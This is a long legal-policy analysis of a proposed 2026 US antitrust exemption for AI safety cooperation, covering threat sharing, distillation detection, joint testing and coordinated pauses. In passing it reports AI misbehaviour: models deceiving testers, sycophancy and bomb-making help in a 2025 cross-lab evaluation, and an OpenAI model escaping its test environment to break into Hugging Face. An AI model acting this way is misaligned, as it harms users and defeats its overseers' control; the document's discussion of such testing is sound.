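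The 2026 bill relies on the 2015 Act, which has lapsed before, to define "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity", its term for the companies and other bodies it protects. If the Act lapses again, the bill will refer to definitions that are no longer in force. A court would probably still apply them, because Congress's meaning would be plain, but an exemption is meant to spare companies that argument. The sponsors could avoid the problem by copying both definitions into the bill. The technical definitions, such as "cyber threat indicator", would survive a lapse because Congress moved them into the Homeland Security Act in 2022, but the 2026 bill does not use them.

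### Defining the information or defining the purpose

Under the 2015 Act, whether a company can share information depends first on what kind it is. A company can share information that describes a vulnerability if it does so for a cybersecurity purpose. Under the U.S. Senate text of the 2026 bill, companies may exchange any "information or assistance relating to" a covered risk, provided they act in good faith and solely to deal with that risk. Dealing with a risk includes identifying, testing, analysing, preventing and investigating it. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so one developer could lend another a team of engineers.

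The older method, a statutory list of the information companies may share, suits cautious in-house lawyers because they can check a document against the list without guessing how a judge will see the company's motives. They can also give engineers standing permission to send anything on the list.

But the list fits computer security much better than it fits AI. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, resembles a "method of defeating a security control", yet the statute defines security controls as protections for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, the computer system may be working perfectly. An evaluation showing that a model deceives its testers would be just as hard to fit into the list, although a developer would very much want to know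 about it. The list also includes "any other attribute" of a threat, but the threat must still be to computer systems or data.

Under the 2026 bill, a researcher can report a danger that nobody foresaw, as long as it falls within one of the six risks. But the bill's phrase "relating to" covers far more than warnings. The planned release date of a model with strong hacking skills relates to a covered risk, as do the computing power behind it and the number of people working on it. The bill expressly excludes price and cost information, but only the companies' purpose separates a protected exchange of these other facts from an illegal one. Companies would have to prove that purpose later in court, using emails and meeting notes.

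Congress could also extend the 2015 Act's list. Daniel favours renewing the Act unchanged for a few years while lawmakers update it for AI. He thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would "absolutely" add definitions for things like distillation attacks. Section 1706 of the House defense bill would add a definition of AI to the 2015 Act. Either route would give companies a list to check, but would not help much with risks that have little to do with computer security, such as biological weapons.

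### Distillation as a test case

AI companies might need to pool information to counter distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Suppose a laboratory wants to copy the abilities of several American models. It opens 3,000 accounts under false names, spread across three developers. Each account asks ten questions a day, about as many as a student doing homework, and the laboratory trains its own model on the 30,000 daily answers. No developer can see the whole campaign. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that the information needed to counter distillation "is distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors".

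According to Just Security, Meserole also testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12–18 months, and that distillation has helped cut the lead to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between closed models and freely downloadable ones also narrowed, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither estimate separates the effect of distillation from that of the other laboratories' own research, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the lead better detection would restore.

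The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has identified four kinds of information that developers could usefully share. They include account indicators, which are traits that fake accounts have in common, such as the same payment card or near-identical email addresses. They also include network origins, which are the internet addresses and hosting companies that the accounts' questions come from, and behavioural patterns, such as hundreds of accounts working through the same set of mathematics problems around the clock.

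A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and it is hard to work back from the code to the text. Two developers can therefore compare hashes to find prompts they both received, without revealing any that do not match. With an ordinary hash, however, changing a single letter produces a completely different code, so a distiller can avoid a match by slightly rewording each prompt. Someone who guesses a short or common prompt can also hash the guess and check it against the shared codes.

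None of the four reveals a developer's prices or product plans to a rival, provided that the accounts belong to a distiller. Some will belong to genuine customers. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, said in Senate testimony that people widely accept some distillation by researchers who are not trying to build a commercial rival to the original model (Toner 2026). A hospital software company that buys thousands of answers to train a small model for sorting patient letters might look much like a distiller.

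If one developer passed that company's account details to another, the second developer would learn the name of a large customer, roughly how much it buys and what it is building, and its sales team could use all of this. If both developers closed the account, the company would lose two suppliers because of one mistake. These details are customer data, however the file is labelled. The sender can reduce these risks by investigating before it shares anything, describing the pattern of activity instead of naming the account holder, and leaving out spending and contract terms. The recipient should then check its own accounts and decide for itself which ones to close.

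An antitrust exemption does not determine whether other laws allow the sender to disclose the data. The 2015 Act allows companies to share threat indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides many privacy rules, but it requires them to remove unrelated personal information. The 2026 bill contains neither the override nor the removal requirement. A developer that gave users' prompts to a rival could still face claims under privacy law or under its own promises to customers.

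Developers cannot safely rely on the 2015 Act to share information about distillation either. Its definition of a "cybersecurity threat" excludes an action that solely violates consumer terms of service. A laboratory that pays for its accounts and asks ordinary questions may be violating only those terms. If it uses stolen cards or breaks into other people's accounts, the Act is much more likely to apply. The 2026 bill narrows this gap by counting systematic querying as unauthorized access.

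### What the Frontier Model Forum's members already share

All six members of the Forum share safety information under a voluntary agreement. Meserole (2026) explained in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities specific to the most advanced models, and extends to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as well as cyber risks. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he did not ask for an exemption.

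In April, Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were starting to work through the Forum to detect distillation. If the companies worked only on detection, this is consistent with Meserole's account that members discuss how to identify distillation but not how to counter it.

The members' distinction between identifying distillation and countering it makes legal sense. Companies identify distillation by exchanging facts about somebody else's conduct. To counter it together, they might adopt the same identity checks for new customers, close accounts on a shared blocklist, or hide the reasoning steps that make a model's answers useful for training. These are decisions about whom to serve and on what terms, which rivals normally make separately. Under the 2026 bill, the exchange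 of indicators would fall within the information clause. A joint ban on certain accounts would fit better under the clause on joint limits, which requires notice. Companies can avoid much of the legal difficulty if they pool the facts and then decide separately how to respond.

### Sorting information from safe to sensitive

Rivals can break antitrust law by exchanging information even if they never agree on how to use it. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest prices they charged particular customers. They had not agreed to charge a set price, but the Supreme Court found a violation because the exchange tended to keep prices stable.

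Mondaq's commentary on AI safety treats sharing threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as similar to ordinary cybersecurity sharing. It considers sharing information about capabilities, release timing and training investment more likely to raise competition concerns. The distinction depends on whether the information mainly concerns the danger or the company's own commercial plans. The table applies this distinction to twelve kinds of information, from the safest to share to the most sensitive.

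| Information | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability reports on software that several developers use | Clearly safe | They describe a defect, and everyone who fixes it benefits |
| Attackers' internet addresses and malware signatures | Clearly safe | They concern the attacker and fit the 2015 Act's definitions |
| Jailbreak patterns | Safe | The same trick often works on several companies' models |
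| Defensive techniques, such as a filter for questions about nerve agents | Safe | Sharing saves duplicated work, provided each company stays free to use something else |
| Incident reports | Usually safe | They concern past events, but may mention customers or unreleased products |
| Evaluation results for released models | Usually safe | A rival can buy access and run many of the tests itself |
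| Indicators of suspected distillation | Depends on detail | A pattern is safe, but the identity of a genuine customer is not |
| Dangerous capabilities of unreleased models | Sensitive | They give early warning, but also show what a rival will soon sell |
| Computing power planned for the next training run | Sensitive | It suggests the size, cost and timing of the next model |
| Release dates | Very sensitive | Each company can time its own launch to match, or wait |
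| Customers' names and spending | Clearly sensitive | Rivals could divide customers between them |
| Prices | Clearly sensitive | Members of a cartel need them to agree a price and catch cheats |

An incident report's place in the table depends on what its author includes. Sandra Joyce, who leads threat intelligence at Google, told the June hearing that her team had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). Other developers could use a report on how the criminals phrased their requests and which safeguards failed. A report on the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face should likewise explain how the model got out of its test environment, but it does not need to mention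 the model's planned price or release date.

Information about unreleased capabilities is the hardest kind to classify, because sharing it can improve safety but also give rivals competitively sensitive information. If a developer discovers that its next model can break into most corporate networks, its rivals should know before somebody steals the model, and they should check their own models for the same skill. But they would also learn from the warning that the developer is ahead of them, and perhaps that it will launch soon. One of them might then rush out its own model, which would make everyone less safe. The developer can reduce the warning's commercial value by describing the dangerous skill and the safeguard it needs, while leaving out the model's scores on general tasks and its release schedule.

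Under the bill, companies that agree to delay a release must notify the Justice Department first, but companies that only exchange information need not. This is a weakness when the information is a release date. Two developers could tell each other, citing the risk of cyberattacks, that they expect to hold their new models until March. Each might then wait, expecting the other to do the same. If someone sued, the developers would have to prove that the exchange was purely for safety, and a court might find that they had really agreed on a delay. But the Justice Department might never learn of the exchange. A drafter could require the same notice for any exchange of future release dates or planned training compute.

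The positions in the table suggest combining the methods of the 2015 Act and the 2026 bill. The statute could list vulnerability reports, attack data, jailbreak patterns, defensive techniques and incident reports as protected kinds of information, so that a lawyer could quickly approve sharing them. Prices and customer details would never qualify. Other information would have to pass a purpose test and meet extra conditions, such as notice or the use of an intermediary. These rules would slow companies little in an emergency, because most urgent warnings belong to the protected kinds.

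### What the receiving company must do

Under the 2026 bill, a company that receives information or assistance keeps its exemption only if it uses what it received for a covered security purpose and has "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. The condition applies only to the recipient, so a developer that sends an honest warning keeps its own exemption even if a rival's sales team misuses the warning. This is sensible, since few developers would send warnings if they had to police how recipients used them. In a two-way exchange, both companies are recipients and both need the controls.

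The 2015 Act requires companies to guard indicators with a "security control" against unauthorized access, mainly so that outsiders cannot steal them. It also requires recipients to respect lawful restrictions that the sender places on the information. The controls in the 2026 bill are instead meant to stop a company from using a rival's information in its own business. A careful company needs both kinds of control. A shared list of unfixed vulnerabilities would be valuable to hackers, and Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the June hearing that owners had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed through its Mythos model.

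The sponsors did not define "reasonable". A large developer could give incoming reports to a small security team, keep them away from staff who set prices or plan products, log who opens them and delete them after a fixed period. A start-up with ten employees cannot separate these roles, because the same people work on security and products. A court would presumably allow for a company's size, but the bill does not instruct it to.

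Companies can control the information in files more easily than what their employees learn from each other. The engineer who best understands a jailbreak may also be building the company's next model. If she hears in a meeting how a rival trained its model to resist the attack, she will still know it when she returns to her own work. The problem grows when companies lend each other staff, which the bill counts as assistance. Written reports are therefore safer than open conversation, though slower, and a company that lends engineers can choose people who know little about its future products.

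Read literally, the wording also requires a recipient to use the information for a security purpose to keep its protection. A company that files away a warning about a flaw its models do not have could therefore lose protection without doing anything wrong. A court would probably reject that reading, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by instead forbidding use for any purpose other than security. At present nobody checks the controls unless the exchange ends up in court, so the sponsors could also require participants to keep a written policy and a log of exchanges.

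### Delay, aggregation and a neutral intermediary

Companies can also change the form of sensitive information before they share it. In the best-known official guidance on how to do this, the Justice Department and the FTC said in 1996 that they would not normally challenge hospitals for exchanging price and wage surveys if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. At least five hospitals had to contribute to each published figure, none could account for more than 25% of it, and the figures could not let readers identify any one hospital's data. Both agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. Justice Department officials argued that modern software can extract competitive value even from old or pooled data.

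Delayed sharing works badly for the information that matters most in an attack. A criminal may abandon an internet address within days, so a three-month-old warning about it is almost useless. Delay suits evaluation results better, because a developer can often send only an urgent warning before the model is on sale and share detailed scores afterward. For a vulnerability, a short delay may improve safety by giving the software's owner time to fix the flaw before many people know about it.

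Aggregation means combining several companies' figures so that no single company's figure is visible. It works for counts of incidents, such as the number of attempts to get help with a biological weapon across all developers in a month, but it works badly for training compute because few companies build the most advanced models. The Forum's six members could barely have met the old health care conditions. A developer that knows its own figure and can guess two or three others could estimate the rest.

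A neutral intermediary is the most promising way to fight distillation. Each developer would send its account indicators and hashed prompts to an independent body, which would look for matches and tell each developer only about its own accounts, for example that 40 of them match a campaign seen elsewhere. No developer would see another's customers, and each would decide for itself what to do. The Forum could run this service, but because its members fund it, it would need staff who do not answer to any one member. The intermediary would also be a recipient under the 2026 bill and would need its own internal controls.

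A government body could do the same job. Many developers already have voluntary channels with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models. But Meserole also asked in testimony when the public could obtain sensitive material that companies volunteer to the government. The bill's confidentiality rule covers only notices to the Justice Department about delays and limits. A drafter who wants companies to send distillation data to another agency would have to extend the rule to that data.

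An intermediary cannot make every exchange safe. If it collected six companies' planned release dates and sent the list to all of them, each would learn what it would have learned by asking the others. Courts also do not excuse rivals for coordinating through a go-between. In *United States v. Apple* (2015), a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among competing book publishers to raise e-book prices, although Apple was their retailer.

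## Joint testing and common capability thresholds

Developers who warn each other about dangerous models also need a way to measure danger. "Common safety standards" can mean that companies build a shared test, run it on each other's models, agree on the score that counts as dangerous, or agree on what each must do when a model reaches that score. A statute can protect some of these activities without protecting the rest.

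### From a shared test to a shared rule

Suppose three developers are worried about models that can break into computer networks. Their engineers write 200 practice break-ins and a program that scores the results. This is ordinary joint research. Each company saves the cost of writing the whole test alone, and none has promised anything about its products.

If the developers then run the test on each other's models, each learns something about a rival. Scores for unreleased models therefore need the same protections as other competitively sensitive information.

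Next, the developers agree on a capability threshold, under which a model counts as dangerous if it completes at least 100 of the 200 break-ins. Rivals have now jointly made a judgement that each would otherwise make alone, but they still have no obligations to each other. When its model reaches the threshold, one company might add monitoring, another might sell only to vetted customers, and a third might release the model and publish its reasons.

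The standard becomes a restraint when the developers agree that any model scoring 100 must stay off the market until it passes further checks. The test and threshold are unchanged, but each company can no longer decide for itself whether to sell. A customer who would have bought from the third company has no other company to buy from.

Even without a written promise, a court could find that companies that agreed on a score also agreed on how to respond to it, if everyone at the meeting understood "dangerous" to mean "do not release". Companies that want only a shared measurement should say in writing that each remains free to respond as it chooses.

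A common standard can also make products less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed on technical limits for cleaning diesel exhaust. All three could have cleaned it better than the law required, and the agreement spared them from competing to do so. AI developers could similarly agree to run only tests that are easy to pass, or to set the capability threshold so high that none of their models would reach it for years.

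### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. The companies did not set a score that would count as dangerous or agree on how to respond to the results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two of Anthropic's own, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

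In the most laborious part of the work, an AI agent based on Claude played users and other characters in thousands of simulated conversations. These started from 250 scenarios, many of which tempted the model being tested to do something harmful. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed advice on making bombs and attacking sporting events, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

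OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and invented more.

Both companies warned against using the results for exact comparisons, since each knew its own models better and had more access to them. The results are also weak evidence of how people used these models in practice, because the scenarios were deliberately extreme and each company had relaxed some safety filters for the other.

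The exercise carried little antitrust risk. Both companies used the public interface that any business can pay to access, and Anthropic's researchers could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators kept unreleased models out of the tests. If so, that caution had a drawback, because Anthropic found the problems with GPT-4.1 when customers were already using it.

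Each company also decided for itself what to do about the findings. OpenAI said that Anthropic's criticisms broadly matched its own research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released by the time the reports came out in August. It also said that more standardised testing tools would make future exercises easier. Anthropic has published some of its tests, so rivals can use the same test without an agreement between them.

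### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can have an unreleased model tested without showing it to a rival by giving an outside evaluator access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

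Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Holland & Knight point out that these arrangements do not require an agreement between competitors, because each developer can sign its own contract. However, an evaluator that works inside several companies will know the unreleased capabilities and plans of all of them. A statute that protects testing through an evaluator should let the evaluator give each company only that company's own results, plus whatever the evaluator publishes to everyone.

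The companies also choose their own evaluators. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. It says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion to act as an evaluator, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

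That announcement also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Developers could usefully write some together. But if they agreed that every evaluator must let the developer veto publication, no evaluator could get better terms from another company, and the public would learn less about all the companies. An exemption for "testing standards" should not cover an agreement to limit scrutiny.

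### Amodei's checkpoints

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators the first step of its plan and puts joint standards in the second. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislators prepare laws.

Holland & Knight describes how the proposed checkpoints might work. A model that shows capability X, such as exploiting software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, would have to satisfy certifications Y and Z before its developer could continue to develop or release it. The certifications would concern alignment, meaning whether the model reliably does what its developers intend.

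Capability X is a test plus a threshold, and companies could agree on it without restricting anyone. They could also publish Y and Z as recommended checks. But if they promise each other not to continue until a model has passed them, they have agreed on a condition for selling it, which a court could treat as an output restriction. A ban on further development restricts more than a ban on release, because it also delays the products that would come next.

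Whoever grants the certificates would have a lot of power. A large company with hundreds of safety researchers might satisfy Y in a month, while a start-up with the same kind of model might need a year. If the large companies choose and pay the certifier, the start-up has good reason to doubt that the year is necessary. Felstead discusses a stronger version in which one developer's failed test obliges its rivals to stop work too, which amounts to a coordinated pause.

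### What the research statute covers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the existing law that best fits joint testing. Congress passed it for research in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology, and extended it to production in 1993. It protects a "joint venture", which Felstead notes it defines broadly as a group of activities for purposes such as:

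- theoretical analysis, experiments or systematic study
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
- turning findings into practical applications, including the experimental production and testing of models and prototypes
- producing a product, process or service, and testing connected with that production
- collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information

Running a test on an AI model is an experiment, so it hardly matters that the "models" Congress had in mind in 1984 were not AI models. Felstead thinks the definition would probably cover developers who design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks.

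The Act also lists activities that do not count as part of a joint venture. These include exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the venture does not reasonably require, dividing markets, and agreeing to restrict how any of the companies markets or provides a product. They also include restricting the companies' other research, except as reasonably needed to protect the venture's secrets.

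With these exclusions, the Act protects joint testing but not agreements on how to respond to the results. The three developers could build their 200 break-ins, run them and study the results under the Act. It probably also covers a common danger score, as long as the score is only a conclusion from the research. The Act would not protect a promise to withhold a model that reaches the score, because that restricts the provision of a product, or a promise to stop training, because that restricts other research. A court could therefore apply the per se rule to either promise.

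Even joint testing fits the Act better when it is formal. Felstead points out that the definition of a joint venture may include work without a contract, but the clause guaranteeing rule-of-reason treatment applies only to people "making or performing a contract". Two engineers who call each other because the same jailbreak works on both companies' models may have no contract, and so may fall outside that clause.

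To limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses, the partners must also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then publishes the names and a general description of the work in the Federal Register. The partners must notify the agencies again if the membership changes.

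A five-year testing consortium can easily manage this. But in a week of urgent work, the engineers might fix the problem before the lawyers finish the agreement. The partners might also not want to announce that they are jointly investigating a flaw that attackers have not found yet. The notification also does not stop anyone from suing. The Act may let defendants recover their legal fees, but mainly when the claim was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

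The 2026 bill suits quick work better, because companies can test for a listed risk together without a contract or advance notice. But an agreement on what score counts as dangerous does not fit neatly into the bill, because it goes beyond exchanging information without delaying or limiting anything. A lawyer would have to argue that choosing the score is part of identifying the risk. That argument is reasonable, but the sponsors could make it unnecessary by naming thresholds in the text.

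### Protection for standards bodies

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the research statute to organisations that write voluntary standards. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and an organisation that notifies the agencies within 90 days of starting an activity faces only actual damages. The protection covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard, and using it to check whether products conform, but not fixing prices or dividing markets.

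To qualify as a standards body, an organization must have procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals, and consensus. The Frontier Model Forum probably would not qualify now, because its six members are all large technology companies. It would have to give start-ups, customers and independent researchers a real say in its decisions. Felstead suggests exploring whether an auditor that tests every company's models could count as a standards body, but an auditor working under private contracts would also have difficulty meeting these requirements.

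Congress protected the standards organisation but not the companies that take part. A competitor that stands to profit from a standard can still owe triple damages if it breaks antitrust law while helping to write the standard. AI developers that sent staff to a qualifying body to work on thresholds would therefore still be at risk, although the body itself would be fairly safe.

### How steel makers captured a safety code

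In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court dealt with companies that had used a safety standard against a rival. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code lists the approved kinds of conduit, the pipes that carry electrical wiring through buildings. Most conduit was steel, but Indian Head made a plastic kind and proposed that the association approve it for the 1981 edition.

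An expert panel supported the proposal, which then needed a majority at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct their voters. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

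Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million before tripling. Allied Tube argued that because governments would adopt the code, it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the outcome. The justices accepted that safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and procedures keep interested companies from biasing the process. The steel makers were free to present scientific evidence against plastic conduit, but not to pack the meeting.

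The jury awarded damages only for the sales that Indian Head lost because the code left plastic out, not for sales lost because governments based laws on the code. A nonbinding standard can therefore drive a product out of the market if buyers rely on it.

An AI threshold could do the same. Suppose that several companies selling access to closed models publish a standard under which a model with strong hacking skills is safe only if its developer can withdraw it from every user. No developer that publishes its model's weights could comply, even though the standard sounds neutral. Hospitals and banks might then refuse to use open models without anyone ordering them to. The companies could also influence the result earlier by choosing test questions on which their own models score well.

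### Wording that leaves each company its own response

A drafter could protect the shared measurement and leave out the shared response with a clause like this:

> (a) Developers do not violate the antitrust laws by doing any of the following together, if their sole purpose is to identify or measure a covered artificial intelligence security risk:
>
> (1) building, maintaining or publishing a test;
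>
> (2) running a test on one another's models, directly or through an independent evaluator, and exchanging the results; or
>
> (3) choosing and publishing a capability threshold, with the evidence for it.
>
> (b) Subsection (a) does not protect an agreement about what any developer will do when a model reaches a threshold, including an agreement to delay, limit or stop the training, release or sale of a model.
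>
> (c) Subsection (a) does not protect an agreement to use only the shared tests, to adopt no stricter threshold, to prevent a developer from reporting its own results, or to shape a test or threshold to exclude a competitor.
>
> (d) Only an independent evaluator, or staff with no role in pricing, sales or product planning, may receive another developer's results for an unreleased model.

Subsection (b) does not forbid agreements on a common response, but they would remain under ordinary antitrust law or a separate provision with stricter conditions, such as the 2026 bill's clause on joint limits. Subsection (c) addresses the problems in the diesel and conduit cases. Requiring developers to publish evidence for a threshold would help outsiders notice a biased one, though developers would need to leave out details that could help an attacker.

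A court would find it hardest to tell separate decisions from a secret agreement. If all three developers restricted their models after scoring 100, each might have reached the same sensible conclusion alone. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need more than evidence that rivals behaved alike. Each developer could therefore publish its own policy in advance, such as "We will not release a model that scores 100." It should not make that policy conditional on what rivals do, because "we will hold ours back if you hold yours back" invites an agreement.

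### What safety advocates think this would lose

Many safety advocates consider the common response the most valuable part of a standard. Felstead (2026) thinks a coordinated pause after a failed test "could be the most practical and useful safety intervention available". A company that restricts a model alone loses customers to rivals that do not, so it may convince itself that its results don't require a restriction. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) makes the related argument that voluntary codes are only as good as their weakest participant and that nobody enforces them.

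Some evidence suggests that companies do act alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training. Amodei argues that good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers who care about safety. OpenAI needed no exemption to match Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators.

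In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes that promise but thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they described, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He doubts that testing and auditing have any "teeth" unless someone can act on the results, and he suspects that a company could game its own risk reports. Published thresholds would make broken promises easier to see, but a company could still reach a threshold, explain why the danger is manageable and release the model.

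Congress could answer much of this objection by passing a law that requires a response. Felstead notes that developers do not violate antitrust law when they stop work because a law or regulation requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now asks for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development. Such a law would also bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

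Brookings proposes a middle course: companies would develop standards under government supervision. Its models are the industry body that sets rules for stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission and the one that sets rules to prevent blackouts under the federal energy regulator. It also praises the enforceable ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ban on competitive bidding the Supreme Court struck down in 1978. Under this approach, AI companies could propose a checkpoint, and a public agency would decide whether to make it binding. The agency could reject a checkpoint that mainly kept out a competitor.

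## Deployment delays, coordinated pauses and compute limits

Developers who agree that a model is dangerous may want to jointly hold it back through a deployment delay, a coordinated pause or a compute limit. All three are output restrictions in form, because competitors promise each other to supply less or to supply later. These agreements need an exemption more than any other safety agreements do, and they could also harm customers the most.

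### How the three restraints differ

Suppose two developers finish new models in March and agree to sell neither before June. Customers lose three months of a product that already exists. The loss is fairly easy to estimate, since the developers know what the models can do and what they planned to charge.

If the same developers instead agree in March to start no training until September, customers notice nothing at first because the models on sale stay the same. They lose out later, when the next generation of models arrives late. Nobody can say with confidence what those models would have offered.

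A compute limit restricts an input to AI development. Developers train models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and more calculations have generally produced more capable models. A cap on the calculations in each training run therefore limits the resulting model's capability, though only roughly, because researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same chips. A cap on the computing power for running finished models would be closer to a production quota, since it would limit how many customer questions each developer's models could answer.

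| | Deployment delay | Coordinated pause | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers go without | A finished model | Models that nobody has built yet | More capable models, or more use of existing ones |
| Likely length | Weeks or months | Months, or until researchers solve a problem | Years, since a ceiling has no natural end |
| How members can check on each other | See whether the model is on sale | Inspect training records and data centres | Measure chips, electricity and calculations |
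| Who tends to gain | A member whose own model is unfinished | The member with the best model on sale | A member that needs less computing power |

The last row matters because a member that gains from a restriction has a reason to exaggerate the danger. A delay takes away the head start of the company that finished first, while a training pause lets the company with the best model keep its lead until others can train a better one. A compute limit hurts the companies that have spent most on chips, unless they have already trained a model above the ceiling and can keep selling it.

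Compliance is easiest to check for a deployment delay, although a developer could still use the model internally or sell it privately. Checking a pause or a compute limit requires inside access to each company. The evaluators now working at Anthropic might be able to see whether a large training run is under way, but giving a rival details of it would reveal Anthropic's product plans.

Researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have published the most detailed public design for a pause. Under their design, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models. The developers would then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once they met safety thresholds set in advance.

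In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that the antitrust risk of this design depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and so little risk, but probably little effect. If the companies sign a formal pact, a court could apply the per se rule. A middle option is for each company to sign its own contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. Felstead finds this version easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

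He also identifies a problem that careful design cannot remove. A pause works better if the companies make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and penalise defectors, but each of these features is also evidence of an agreement and its terms. Price-fixing cartels need much the same features because every member is tempted to cheat.

### What the bill's clause covers

Under the U.S. Senate text, companies may "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation.

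The words "otherwise limiting" make the clause much wider than its supporters' usual examples, which involve short delays. They would cover a promise never to publish a model's weights, a permanent ceiling on training compute or a rule that only approved customers may use a model. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei also suggested coordinating on the nature and structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. Coordination on either would count as a limit on training or development.

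OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so developers might sensibly agree to run hacking tests only on computers with no route to the internet. But an exemption for agreements that limit testing would also fit an agreement to do less safety testing. Members of such an agreement would struggle to prove a protective purpose, and the sponsors could rule it out by covering only limits on tests that are themselves dangerous.

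The clause does not limit companies to restricting their own AI. For example, two cloud providers could agree not to host a popular open model, saying that criminals could use it for cyberattacks. They would be limiting the "deployment" of someone else's AI, which might compete with models the providers sell. The bill's list of conduct that stays illegal includes boycotts, but the list applies only to the clause on sharing information. Inserting "their own" before "artificial intelligence" would remove much of this danger.

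The companies must notify the Justice Department beforehand, but they do not need its approval. There is no waiting period, so they could begin a pause the same day they send the notice. The clause does not limit how long a restriction can last or require a condition for ending it. A court might treat the length as part of the "scope" that the notice must describe, but the sponsors did not settle whether companies must send another notice when they extend a pause.

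The Attorney General could use the power to stop a pause that increases the covered risks, for example by letting a careless developer outside the agreement overtake the careful ones inside it. But the Attorney General could not stop a pause because of its cost to customers. A business that paid much higher prices because of a pause would lose its case if the developers proved they acted in good faith and for safety alone, even if the safety benefit was tiny.

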